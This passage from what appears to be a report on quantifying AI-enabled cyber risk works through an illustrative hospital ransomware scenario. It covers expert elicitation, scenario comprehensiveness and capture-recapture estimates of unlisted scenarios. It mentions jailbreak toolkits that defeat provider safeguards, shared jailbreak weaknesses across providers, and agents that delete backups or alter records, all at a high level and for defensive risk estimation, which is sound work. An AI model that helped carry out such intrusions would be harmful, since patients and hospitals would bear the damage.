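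Vanschoren concludes that no single method is enough for assessing systemic risk. The five steps show why, since even a perfect capability evaluation would determine only one of the five numbers.

### The calculation

The expected number of severe outages a year is the product of the five values:

20 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05

That is one severe outage every 20 years on average, which is half the tolerated rate. For each network, it is 0.5% a year, close to the 0.6% assumed earlier.

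To estimate the harm, the analysts multiply this rate by the average harm per outage. If a severe outage makes a hospital network postpone 2,500 treatments (an illustrative figure), the expected harm is 0.05 × 2,500 = 125 postponed treatments a year. This is a long-run average. Most years would have no severe outage, and a year with one would have about 2,500 postponed treatments. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, which a risk curve shows. They also expect damage per attack to have a "fat tail", meaning that rare, enormous losses account for much of the average, and they doubt that experts can judge such losses intuitively. The analysts should therefore estimate the worst outages separately.

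The 0.5 for the model's capability could mean two things. It could mean that the model succeeds in half of all attempts, because some networks are harder to attack than others. Or it could express doubt about whether the model can carry out the attack at all, in which case the answer is the same for every attempt. The true rate is then either 0 or 0.1 outages a year, and 0.05 is the average of the two. A capability evaluation that removed the doubt could bring the estimate to the tolerance even though nothing in the world had changed, and a provider that reports only the 0.05 hides this possibility.

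### A shock that weakens two safeguards at once

The calculation above uses ordinary conditions. Now suppose that somebody publishes a toolkit containing a new jailbreak and a way to exploit remote-access software that most hospitals use. The probability that the provider's safeguards fail rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the probability that the hospital's defences fail rises from 0.2 to 0.4:

20 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5

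The rate is now one severe outage every two years, ten times as high as before and five times the tolerance. Testing the safeguards one at a time would have shown only a fivefold increase for one and a twofold increase for the other.

The 0.5 applies only while the shock lasts. If such a shock affects one year in ten, the long-run average is:

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095

This is just inside the tolerance. But an analyst who didn't know about the common cause might average each failure rate over all the years before multiplying. The averages are 0.14 for the provider's safeguards and 0.22 for the hospital's defences, which gives 0.077 outages a year. Both averages are correct, but the result is about a fifth too low because the two tend to fail in the same years.

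Murray and colleagues handle shared causes by adding them to the model. Their models are Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show which probabilities depend on which others. A node for "toolkit published" would have arrows to both safeguards. They kept such links to a minimum in their cyber models and left out, for instance, the likelihood that more criminals will try an attack as it becomes easier. In the hospital example, the toolkit would probably also raise the number of attempts above 20. If attempts doubled, the rate during the shock would be 1 a year instead of 0.5.

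### Running the calculation in reverse

To reverse the calculation, the analysts start from the tolerance and solve for one of the steps. With the other four values unchanged, the rate is 0.5 times the probability that the provider's safeguards fail. It reaches 0.1 when that probability is:

0.1 ÷ (20 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.2

The provider's safeguards could therefore become twice as likely to fail before the risk from this scenario alone exceeds the tolerance. The actual margin is smaller because the tolerance also has to cover every other scenario in the set.

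*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that thresholds should be quantitative even when the estimates are uncertain, so that people can tell when they are approaching one. The 0.2 helps with this because a provider can test its safeguards every month, whereas it can't observe a rate of one outage in 20 years.

Checking for a safety margin requires a large enough test. Suppose testers succeed in 3 of 30 attempts, which suggests a failure rate of 0.1. If the true rate were 0.2, they would still get three or fewer successes about one time in eight. So 30 attempts can't clearly distinguish a rate of 0.1, which leaves a comfortable margin, from a rate of 0.2, which leaves none.

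The estimate is the product of five values, so doubling any one of them doubles the estimate and brings it to the tolerance. This would happen, for example, with 40 attempts a year, a model that is certainly capable, a 0.4 chance that the hospital's defences fail, or a 0.5 chance of slow recovery. If all five values are about 15% too low, the true rate is also at the tolerance. Estimates in this field are rarely accurate to within 15%, so a result of half the tolerance leaves a smaller margin of safety than it appears to.

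### How experts' probabilities are elicited and combined

Most of the five values rest partly on judgement, so the way analysts collect that judgement can decide the result. Murray and colleagues, who work at the research organisation SaferAI and elsewhere, used a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine answered alone before and after discussing the questions in an online workshop, as in other structured elicitation. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, led the discussion.

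For each value the experts answered four questions:

- What is the lowest plausible value?
- What is the highest plausible value?
- What is your best guess?
- How confident are you that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest?

Experts chose their own range and then stated their confidence in it, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. They also had to explain their reasons. To connect these judgements with tests of a model, the researchers showed the experts a benchmark task and asked, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at one step of an attack if this were the hardest task its AI could solve. One ransomware scenario had ten values to estimate for each of five increasingly difficult tasks, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. To save effort, the researchers skipped any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

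The researchers then turned each expert's answers into a probability distribution. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used one whose average is:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

The most likely value can differ a lot from the average. Suppose an expert thinks the number of attempts on the hospitals is most likely 20, but could be as low as 5 or as high as 95. The average is (5 + 4 × 20 + 95) ÷ 6 = 30. Using 30 instead of 20 raises the estimate from 0.05 to 0.075 outages a year. Multiplying the experts' most likely values would miss this increase.

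To combine the experts' estimates, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every step from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times. Using only one expert per round preserves the connections between that expert's views. Suppose one expert gives the two ordinary failure rates for the provider and the hospital, 0.1 and 0.2, and another gives the two from the shock, 0.5 and 0.4. Their results are 0.05 and 0.5 outages a year, which average 0.275. Averaging their answers to each step first would give only 0.225. The analysts should also publish the two separate results, because an average doesn't show that one expert puts the risk at half the tolerance and the other at five times the tolerance.

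The procedure doesn't remove ordinary mistakes. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose guesses were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 across the nine experts and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some outliers were about as sure of themselves as everyone else. One expert apparently ignored the no-AI starting figure and gave a value only a third as large. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. A facilitator can catch such answers by asking the expert about them before the final round.

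Murray and colleagues describe a check on reviewers in the companion paper on their method. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. This was a small test with one reviewer, and it shows only that he could spot wrong numbers, but any provider could easily repeat it.

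### What the cyber models found

Each of the nine models follows the same pattern as the hospital calculation, multiplying the number of criminal groups, the attempts per group each year, the probability of success and the damage per attack. The result is an expected yearly loss in dollars.

The ransomware model shows how uncertain such inputs can be, even before AI is considered. It covers groups of about ten people who attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. To estimate the number of these groups, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminal affiliates, who rent ransomware from larger gangs. They assumed that roughly 200 were groups of the right kind and that 80 of those attacked firms of this size. They then assumed that 40% of the 80 both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through a software flaw. That left about 10 groups, with a range from 1 to 40.

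The 40% came from the source whose figure was easiest to use. Other sources reported a related but different quantity, that 83% to 96% of ransomware cases involve data theft. If the true share were 83%, the chain would give 19 groups instead of 10. One doubtful percentage can therefore nearly double the estimated risk, and in the hospital example a doubling is enough to reach the limit.

The researchers compared the estimated risk in three situations: with no useful AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The October 2025 AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. The AI that could solve every task increased it further. No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios, but the number of attempts per group was never the largest contributor. The estimates for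 the October 2025 AI are already out of date because newer models have replaced it.

The estimated risk fell in two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large firms. This may be because weak AI tools get in the way of skilled attackers, but it may also be a product of the method. Human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, the ransomware attack on smaller firms. For the other eight, the researchers asked a language model to answer in the role of five different security specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The model often gave narrower, more even ranges than the starting estimates of the risk without AI. Cutting off the long upper end of a range lowers its average, so the estimated risk can fall even if nobody believes the actual risk has fallen.

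Both human experts and a language model made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. Because these differences multiply, the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's. The model also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, which contradicts the question's assumptions. Agreement on individual probabilities is therefore weak evidence that a language model can replace experts for the whole calculation. Until someone finds out which estimates were closer to the truth, the eight scenarios without human estimates are better used for comparing steps within an attack than for setting a tolerance.

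Murray and colleagues also assumed that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities. They left out the provider's safeguards because recent reports showed that determined criminals could get round them. They suggest multiplying by the probability of getting access once safeguards improve; the 0.1 in the hospital example is this probability. Their models don't include new defences either, so they may overstate the risk where defenders adapt quickly.

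### Why vivid detail misleads

Detailed stories seem more believable than broad categories such as "a break-in through a supplier", partly because they are easier to picture. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when someone judges two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. This is always a mistake, because whenever both events happen, each of them happens.

Suppose criminals have a 1% chance per year of getting in through a supplier. The scanner story adds four details: the supplier maintains the scanners, the attack starts at a weekend, the agent gets from the scanners to the patient records, and it encrypts them before anyone notices. If each detail has a probability of 0.5 given the ones before it, the full story has a probability of 1% × 0.5⁴, or about 0.06% a year. Someone who has just read the story might easily estimate 2%.

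To correct for this, the analysts ask for the probability of the broad category before anyone reads the story. They then remove details that don't affect the harm, such as the day of the week if the hospital has the same staff every day, and ask how likely each remaining step is given the previous ones. If the story still has a higher probability than its category, they return both numbers to the estimator. The estimator may have given the category 1% without thinking of maintenance firms, in which case the story may be a good reason to raise the category's probability instead of lowering the story's.

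Splitting a scenario into steps can cause the opposite error. Ten steps with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of only 0.35, so an analyst can make almost any attack look unlikely by adding steps. Criminals who fail at one step may find another way round it that the scenario doesn't include. Murray and colleagues accept that narrower steps are easier to estimate but leave out more of these alternatives. A standard remedy is to add a "leak", a small probability that the attack succeeds by some unlisted path, but they set theirs to zero for simplicity. Experts may also imagine different methods for the same step, so that their combined answers don't describe any attack that could really happen.

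They stop splitting the attack into smaller steps once an expert can estimate each one, and they leave out any step that the attack could succeed without. A further check would be to ask a few experts for the probability of the whole attack without showing them the steps. In the hospital example, the whole margin is a factor of two, so a larger gap between the experts' answer and the product of the step probabilities deserves an explanation.

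### Failures shared by several providers

The hospital calculation so far covers only one provider, but criminals blocked by one provider can try another. Suppose three providers offer equally capable agents, and each provider's safeguards fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one provider's safeguards fail is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. This raises the estimate to about 0.14 severe outages a year, which is above the tolerance, although each provider's own calculation still gives 0.05.

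If the three providers have the same weakness, so that a jailbreak works on all of them or none, the chance that criminals find a way in falls back to 0.1. But when a jailbreak does work, all three models fail at once. Every criminal group gets access in the same week, the number of attempts rises, and a hospital that uses one of these models for its own defence can't safely switch to another. The average from ordinary years is a poor guide to the harm in such a week.

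Mehta compares the situation with banking before the 2008 crisis, when supervisors checked each bank but paid too little attention to risks that many banks shared. Reviews of individual AI models have the same gap. A jailbreak discovered at one company might work on similar systems elsewhere before any company can respond through its own review.

In the first part of the proposal, companies, outside testers and researchers would report dangerous capabilities and security failures to a government coordinator, which would pass the reports to expert groups with response plans agreed in advance. In the second part, three measures would determine how strict a company's controls must be. The first measure multiplies the computing power used in training by scores for the model's autonomy and reach to estimate how much damage it could do. The second measure is the weighted total of testing hours,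 and the third is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Controls would tighten when capabilities across the industry advance quickly, much as banks build up extra capital during a credit boom.

The reporting part would help most with the shock in the hospital example. A provider that learned of the jailbreak from a competitor's report could rerun the calculation with safeguard failure set to 0.5 before criminals used the jailbreak. The three measures would help less, because two companies can have identical scores whether or not the same jailbreak works on both. Mehta would have the coordinator look for signs of such shared weaknesses in the reports.

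The plan is a voluntary pilot with no legal powers. It also covers only systems that AI companies use internally, so it would have to expand to cover the agents that criminals rent. Until something like it exists, a provider can at least run one scenario in which its competitors' safeguards fail at the same time as its own.

### What to record

Mehta observes that finding a risk is not the same as acting on it. The record of a stress test should therefore state which decision depends on the result and who makes it. For the hospital example, the record could look like this, again with illustrative content.

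| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Current model version; ten hospital networks; one year; an attempt includes all retries |
| Values and evidence | The five values, each with its range, its source, its date and the names of the estimators |
| What happened in the rehearsal | The technicians restored the records in 60 hours; for 3 hours nobody knew who could block the agent's account |
| Dependence | A published toolkit would weaken the provider's safeguards and the hospitals' defences together |
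| Result | 0.05 severe outages a year; 0.5 during the shock; experts' separate results from 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Limit | Safeguard failure of 0.2, or 0.1 if tests show that the model is certainly capable |
| Decision | Above the limit, the head of security stops unverified customers from using the agent on outside computers |
| When to run it again | A new model version, a new jailbreak, or a safeguard test with more than 3 successes in 30 |

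The analysts should write the decision row before they see the result. Otherwise a provider that gets an unwelcome number may be tempted to revise the tolerance instead of restricting the agent. If the decision would be the same for every value the experts consider plausible, a more precise estimate won't change it, and the analysts can move on to another scenario. Here the plausible results lie on both sides of the tolerance, so a larger safeguard test and a better capability evaluation are both worth doing, because either could change what the head of security does.

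## Deciding whether the set is comprehensive enough

The hospital attack alone takes up half of the tolerance. The other half has to cover every other scenario, including those nobody has described, so the provider also needs a standard for deciding when its set of scenarios can support a verdict. Nuclear waste specialists have used several standards, partly because they build scenarios in different ways.

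### A few expert scenarios or thousands of sampled futures

Tosoni and colleagues' 2018 review divides the fourteen repository assessments into two groups. In ten of the assessments, analysts took a "pluralistic" approach, in which experts write a small number of scenarios that each combine several assumptions. In one scenario for Olkiluoto, a canister with a hole in it lies near a fracture in the rock. The hole grows, radioactive material can escape after 1,000 years, erosion has damaged the surrounding clay, and the groundwater is brackish. The repository passes if the radiation stays below the legal limit in every scenario.

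In the other four assessments, analysts took a "probabilistic" approach, in which they gave uncertain factors probability distributions and a computer drew many possible futures from them. In this approach, a scenario is a group of similar futures. For the repository planned at Yucca Mountain in the United States, one scenario contained every future with strong earthquake shaking, another contained every future with magma intrusion, and a "nominal" scenario contained the futures without any disruptive event. A repository passes if the average radiation dose is below the limit and the probability of exceeding the limit is acceptably low.

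Comprehensiveness means something different in each approach. Analysts who write a few scenarios argue that these represent what could happen. That is hard to test, because nobody has measured the full range of possible futures. Analysts who sample futures can define comprehensiveness more precisely, as having the right factors, the right interactions between them, and a sample large enough for a statistically reliable estimate.

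The 15 scenarios in the hospital example form a pluralistic set. If the analysts instead drew ten million futures from their original five factors, they would get a very precise estimate that still left out the scanners' maintenance firm.

### Covering every violation

The review proposes covering every scenario that violates a safety target. This works with both approaches, and it can save effort because analysts may skip scenarios they know are safe.

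Tosoni and colleagues illustrate this with a copper canister under pressure. The load can take six values, from 5 to 60 megapascals, and the target is for some copper to remain. The analysts simulate the heaviest load first and work downwards. The third load, 40 megapascals, is the first to leave some copper. A lighter load can't do more damage, so the three loads below 40 must also meet the target, and the analysts don't need to simulate them.

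The shortcut works only if more load always means more damage. Tosoni and colleagues warn that larger systems may not behave so regularly and that analysts may struggle to identify all the targets. The shortcut fails for the hospital's speed of detection, because noticing an attack early can lead to the cautious shutdown.

The review also suggests leaving out violations whose probability is negligible, but warns about the lottery paradox: each ticket in a large lottery will almost certainly lose, yet one of them wins. In the same way, an analyst could split an attack expected 0.05 times a year into 100 versions that differ in the weekday and the ward, each expected 0.0005 times a year. A cut-off of 0.001 times a year would then exclude every version, and so the whole attack. Analysts can avoid this by applying the cut-off to the broad category before they split it.

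Even so, analysts can't check a set against violations that nobody has thought of.

### When the remaining uncertainty can't change the verdict

In the slides *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis*, Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2019) propose a criterion that allows for some ignorance. They call a set of scenarios comprehensive when the residual uncertainty, meaning the uncertainty about the risk estimate, is small enough to say conclusively whether the system is safe. Analysts calculate a lower and an upper bound on the risk and compare both with the acceptable limit. The system is safe if both bounds are below the limit and unsafe if both are above it. If the limit lies between them, analysts can't tell whether the system is safe, so the set is not yet comprehensive.

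Suppose the analysed scenarios in the hospital example add up to 0.07 severe outages a year across the ten networks, with 0.05 from the attack calculated earlier and 0.02 from the rest. Undescribed scenarios could contribute up to another 0.05, and the tolerance is 0.1. All these numbers are illustrative.

lowest total = 0.07 + 0 = 0.07

highest total = 0.07 + 0.05 = 0.12

The tolerance lies inside this range, so the analysts can't say whether the risk is acceptable. They could call it acceptable if the bound on the undescribed part fell below 0.1 − 0.07 = 0.03. The next table compares this case with three others.

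| Analysed scenarios | Undescribed scenarios, at most | Range of the total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.07 to 0.12 | None |
| 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.07 to 0.09 | Acceptable |
| 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.09 | Acceptable |
| 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.11 to 0.16 | Unacceptable |

In the third row, the analysts have found no new scenarios, but the hospitals have improved their defences, which leaves more of the risk tolerance for scenarios nobody has identified. So whether a set is comprehensive depends on the tolerance and the safeguards as well as on the scenarios. A set can stop being comprehensive as soon as somebody publishes a new jailbreak.

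The last row shows that a provider can reject a model based on a short list of scenarios, because scenarios missing from the list can only add to a total that is already too high. Such a list is comprehensive enough to justify the rejection, but it may be a poor guide to what the provider should fix.

The example treats the analysed scenarios' total of 0.07 as exact. If that total could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.09, the bound on the undescribed part would have to fall below 0.01. It might then take less work to reach a decision by improving the estimates for the known scenarios than by searching longer for unknown ones.

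### The repository calculation

*Comprehensiveness of scenarios in the safety assessment of nuclear waste repositories* (Tosoni, Salo and colleagues, 2019), the full paper behind the slides, applies the criterion to a near-surface repository in Belgium. Like the cyber models described earlier, the calculation uses a Bayesian network, but each probability can lie anywhere within a range. The network then gives the lowest and highest possible probability that the radiation exceeds a safety threshold.

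Some ranges come from disagreement. A companion article, *Definition of the data for comprehensiveness in scenario analysis* (Tosoni, Salo and colleagues, 2020), lists alternative assumptions for each factor. The probability that the concrete blocks holding the waste degrade very fast is 29.5% under one assumption and 0.1% under another. The calculation allows both values and every weighted average of them.

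Other ranges come from having too few computer simulations. For these the slides name the imprecise Dirichlet model, which in its simplest form gives:

lowest probability = n ÷ (N + s)

highest probability = (n + s) ÷ (N + s)

Here N is the number of simulations, n is the number that exceed the threshold, and s is a constant, usually 1 or 2. The formula adds s imaginary simulations. The lower bound assumes that none of them exceed the threshold, and the upper bound assumes that all of them do. With s = 2, the range is 0.2 to 0.6 if one of three simulations exceeds the threshold, and 0.331 to 0.338 if 100 of 300 do.

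With the simulations spread evenly over the possible cases, the probability of exceeding the threshold lay between 0.03% and 99%, a very wide range. An algorithm that chose which cases to simulate narrowed the range by 16.4%, to between 3.30% and 86%. Tosoni and colleagues concluded that the scenarios might not be comprehensive. They stressed that the case study was not an actual safety assessment, so the figures are not evidence about a real repository.

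The criterion was useful here because a single best estimate would have hidden how little the analysts could conclude. But the bounds reflect uncertainty only about factors in the network, so they would have been no wider if the analysts had overlooked a factor. In the hospital example, the same method could give a range for the 0.07, but the 0.05 for undescribed scenarios would still have to be estimated another way.

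The method would also change established practice. The European nuclear waste community has traditionally relied on "what-if" scenarios without probabilities, according to Aalto University's announcement of Tosoni's doctorate, *Defence of doctoral thesis in the field of systems and operations research*. These scenarios can't produce the bounds that the criterion needs.

### A probability for everything else

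One way to estimate the undescribed part is to use the residual category that Kaplan and Garrick added to their list. They argued that this category is more than a logical trick, because it replaces an emotional question about unknown dangers with a question about evidence. They wrote that the evidence always includes the fact that no scenario in this category has happened yet, since any that had would already be on the list.

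They use Bayes' theorem to turn that evidence into a probability:

p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) ÷ p(E)

Here φ is the yearly rate of events in the category, and E is the evidence that none has happened. The analysts start with p(φ), how likely they thought each possible rate was before considering the evidence. They multiply it by p(E | φ), the chance of seeing no events if that rate were correct. Dividing by p(E) makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1. If the events are independent and arrive at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT).

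Suppose the hospital analysts consider three rates of severe outages from undescribed scenarios equally likely at the start.

| Possible rate per year | Probability at the start | After 1 year without such an outage | After 10 years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33% | 36% | 55% |
| 0.05 | 33% | 34% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 30% | 8% |
| Average rate | 0.087 | 0.080 | 0.040 |

After ten quiet years, the analysts can be 92% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.05, the bound used above. They would need about 55 quiet years to be 90% confident that it is 0.01, which is below the required 0.03.

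Kaplan and Garrick could draw on many years of operation at similar power plants, but no provider has ten years of experience with agents that can carry out a whole intrusion. After one year, the results are close to the starting assumptions, so an analyst who started with more optimistic rates would reach a more optimistic answer. Experience also loses relevance when a much more capable model replaces the old one.

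The evidence itself is also flawed. Whenever an unlisted scenario happens, the analysts add it to the list, which empties the residual category again. A provider could therefore be surprised every year and still report that nothing in the category has ever occurred. The evidence is useful only if the analysts fix and date the list in advance, then count the events that were missing from it when they happened.

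### If nobody can list the events

Carpenter and colleagues argue that nobody can list the possible events with the most advanced AI, so probabilistic reasoning "loses much of its meaning". In ordinary uncertainty, people can list the events but don't know their probabilities. More years of data would not by themselves answer this objection. The argument follows a textbook account in which a probability measure requires events that don't overlap and that somebody can describe, though Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that not all probability theorists accept this account.

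They contrast AI, where many harms may not have names yet, with medicine. Doctors may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, how to test for it and what it does to patients. Medicine took more than a century to develop the shared terms, tests and reporting systems needed to count such harms. Climate scientists can likewise measure temperatures, sea levels and the loss of species.

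On this view, the 0.05 for undescribed scenarios is a guess. Kaplan and Garrick's category meets the formal requirements, since "everything not on the list" is a single event that doesn't overlap with the listed ones, but defining the category provides no evidence about its size. The calculation above supports the objection, because after one year most of the answer still came from the starting assumptions.

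Carpenter and colleagues' speculative method doesn't remove the difficulty, because its estimate leaves out unimagined events. Comparing that estimate directly with a tolerance means assuming that the unimagined risk is zero, which is also a guess and the most optimistic one possible.

A provider can reply that it doesn't need to list every cause if it covers outcomes and safeguards. A five-day hospital outage is easy to recognise, even though nobody can list everything that could cause it. Whatever the cause, an outage that long also means the hospital failed to restore its services within 72 hours. The analysts can therefore start a rehearsal with the systems down, without telling the technicians the cause, to test the recovery against attacks that nobody has described.

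This reply works only for outcomes that somebody has named. The hospital analysts left the theft of patient records outside their boundary, so even a perfect study of outages would put no upper bound on that harm. The objection still holds for kinds of harm that nobody has thought of. A provider should therefore claim comprehensiveness only for a named outcome, such as long hospital outages, and not for all of the model's risks.

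Another option is to invest in safeguards that work whatever the cause. Suppose the hospitals keep a copy of their records on a disconnected system and practise restoring it, and this halves the rate from the analysed scenarios to 0.035. If the measure works equally well against undescribed scenarios, the upper bound on their rate falls to 0.025 and the total lies between 0.035 and 0.06. If it does nothing against them, the total lies between 0.035 and 0.085. The risk is acceptable in both cases, even though nobody has found a new scenario.

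The pessimistic case is worth calculating because few safeguards are fully independent of the cause. For example, an agent that quietly altered patient records for months would corrupt the disconnected copy too. The verdict also still depends on the bound of 0.05, so the analysts can report how large the undescribed part would have to be to change the verdict. This threshold was 0.03 before the improvement and is now 0.065. A reviewer who distrusts the bound can then judge whether 0.065 is far enough above it.

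If the range still includes the tolerance, the provider can withhold a verdict, which is honest but doesn't settle what to do. Kaplan and Garrick argued that a risk can be acceptable only as part of an option with its own costs and benefits. Delaying a model is also an option with risks, for example if hospitals could have used the model to find weaknesses in their own systems. And if the bound can never become tight enough, a provider that needs a verdict before release will be tempted to tighten it with optimistic assumptions.

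The provider can reduce that temptation by deciding in advance what happens when no verdict is possible. In the hospital example, it might let only verified customers use the agent on outside computers until the range no longer includes the tolerance. The objection then has a practical effect, because the less the provider can show about undescribed scenarios, the longer the restriction lasts.

### Coverage tables

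Analysts can check what a set contains before anyone estimates what is missing from it. A factor table shows how many scenarios include each state of each factor. The table below covers the 15 hospital scenarios and assumes that the backups are quick to restore in the cautious shutdown and in both attacks through the maintenance firm.

| Factor | Scenarios with each state | What a reviewer might ask |
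|---|---|---|
| Criminals' skill | The scenarios don't separate the three levels | Would thousands of amateurs do the same damage as one professional group? |
| Provider's safeguards | They block the agent: 0; they fail: 15 | Could criminals finish by hand what a blocked agent had started? |
| Way in | Stolen password: 4; unpatched server: 4; email attachment: 4; maintenance firm: 2; not specified: 1 | Which other suppliers have a permanent connection? |
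| Detection | Within an hour: 1; within a day: 6; only when systems fail: 8 | Does noticing early always help? |
| Backups | Restorable within a day: 3; slow to restore: 6; deleted: 6 | Has anyone checked that the backups are free of the agent? |

A zero may be correct, but it needs a written reason. Here the reason is the pruning rule that no harm follows if the provider blocks the agent, and the reviewer's question challenges that rule.

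Checking that every state appears in at least one scenario is a weak test, because dangerous combinations of states may still be missing. Detection and backups have three states each, which makes nine pairs, and the 15 scenarios cover only six. One missing pair is detection within an hour and deleted backups. A fast agent could delete the backups in its first ten minutes and only then set off an alarm. The hospital would notice within the hour and still be down for days, whereas the analysts had assumed that early detection leads to a short outage. This scenario uses only factors already on the list.

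Publishing the table lets other people find mistakes. In the accepted manuscript of their data article, Tosoni and colleagues give two probabilities for crack width that add up to 0.973 instead of 1, probably because somebody swapped two digits. A reader can spot this in seconds in a table but would have missed it in a written summary of the scenarios.

A safeguard table lists the ways each safeguard could fail and shows which of those failures a scenario covers. The table below counts each scenario under the last safeguard that could have kept the outage short.

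| Safeguard | Scenarios | A failure they cover | A failure they don't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of the backups | 6 | The agent deletes them | The agent alters records for weeks, so the backups contain the errors too |
| Speed of restoring the systems | 6 | Intact backups take too long to restore | The only technician who knows the procedure is away |
| Control of suppliers' connections | 1 | The agent returns through the maintenance firm | The firm cuts its connection and the scanners stop working |
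| Procedure for reconnecting the network | 1 | The network stays off for too long | The technicians reconnect it too early |
| Regional plan for moving patients | 1 | Twenty hospitals close at once | The plan is on the network that is down |

This table shows that only one scenario covers each of the last three safeguards, although the set looks balanced in the factor table. A provider choosing where to add scenarios would do better to start with those safeguards than to write a seventh scenario about deleted backups.

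Both tables can be full and still omit something important, because their rows come from the analysts' own list. Before anyone thought of the maintenance firm, the "way in" row would have shown four scenarios for each of its three states, with no gap. The Belgian case study has nine factors, eight of which combine into 576 cases that determine the radiation dose. None of the nine concerns people, so a table covering all 576 cases would still omit someone digging into the repository centuries from now.

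According to the 2018 review, experts may leave factors out because they consider only the ones they know best, misjudge a factor's importance, simplify too much, or drop an idea to fit in with the group. Tosoni and colleagues suggest recording the share of experts who named each factor, which shows where the list depends on one person's knowledge but can't reveal a factor that none of them named. People can also overlook safeguards, because they may not recognise something as a safeguard until it has gone. If the hospital replaces an old telephone line that happened to work without the network, it may not learn how much the staff relied on that line until the next outage.

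The analysts can partly allow for missing rows by adding a state called "some other way" to each factor and writing at least one scenario that uses it. If the factor is how the agent gets in, the scenario starts with the agent already inside the network by an unknown route. If the later safeguards still keep the outage under 72 hours, the unknown route matters less. Otherwise, the verdict depends on how often criminals find such a route.

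## Estimating how much is missing

The verdict on the hospital attack depends partly on scenarios that nobody has described, and so far the bound on their rate has been a guess. Analysts can replace part of that guess with data by comparing lists from separate teams, counting the scenarios proposed only once, checking for a long run of proposals that adds nothing new, or hiding known scenarios to see whether a method finds them again.

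These tests assume a fixed set of scenarios, some of which may be missing from the analysts' list. Kaplan and Garrick's original definition of risk included the list itself. In *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) pointed out that different methods can produce different sets of scenarios for the same problem. The risk would then seem to change with the method, which was awkward for the definition, though they didn't consider it a practical difficulty. They therefore redefined the analysts' list as an approximation to a "true" set that belongs to the problem itself.

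### Two teams searching separately

Suppose two teams list scenarios for long hospital outages without seeing each other's work. Team A finds 30 and Team B finds 24, with 12 on both lists. (All the numbers for the hospital in these tests are illustrative.)

| | On Team B's list | Not on Team B's list |
|---|---|---|
| **On Team A's list** | 12 | 18 |
| **Not on Team A's list** | 12 | unknown |

Biologists use the same kind of data to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and count the marked ones in a second catch. This is called capture-recapture. Here, Team A had found half of Team B's scenarios, so it probably finds about half of all scenarios, which suggests a total of 30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60. A standard correction for small samples, the Chapman estimate, gives:

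total = (30 + 1) × (24 + 1) ÷ (12 + 1) − 1 = 58.6

The teams found 42 different scenarios between them. The estimated total is 59, so about 17 are missing. The usual 95% interval for the total is about 42 to 75, so between 0 and 33 could be missing.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) describes it as the assumption that being caught in one survey doesn't change the probability of being caught in the other. Teams with the same training will tend to think of the same scenarios, which increases the overlap between their lists and makes the estimated total too low.

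A formula that El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999) give in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* can show how much this matters. Without the small-sample correction, the number in the empty cell is:

missing = odds ratio × (18 × 12) ÷ 12

The odds ratio is 1 if the teams are independent, which gives 18 missing scenarios. If being on Team A's list triples the odds that a scenario is also on Team B's, the ratio is 3, which gives 54. The teams can't calculate the ratio from their lists because that requires the number in the empty cell, so they can only try several values and see whether the verdict changes.

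A shared taxonomy can distort the estimate more, by making it too low. If it omits suppliers, the estimate will be the same whether there are five supplier scenarios or fifty. But if one team concentrates on email and the other on servers, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high.

Even independent teams will underestimate the total if some scenarios are much harder to find than others. *Predicting discovery rates of genomic features* (2014) uses the example of rabbits that differ in how easily they are caught, and notes that no amount of data can then rule out a large number of uncaught rabbits.

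Software engineers have tested capture-recapture on inspections, in which several people look for defects in the same document. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared several estimators with the actual number of defects in requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and none of the models was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found underestimation and proposed correcting for it with a factor based on experience. When Briand and colleagues tried to calibrate their models on other inspections, they were limited by both the theory and the data. Calibration would be even harder for an AI provider, because it has no earlier searches for which the total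 number of scenarios is known.

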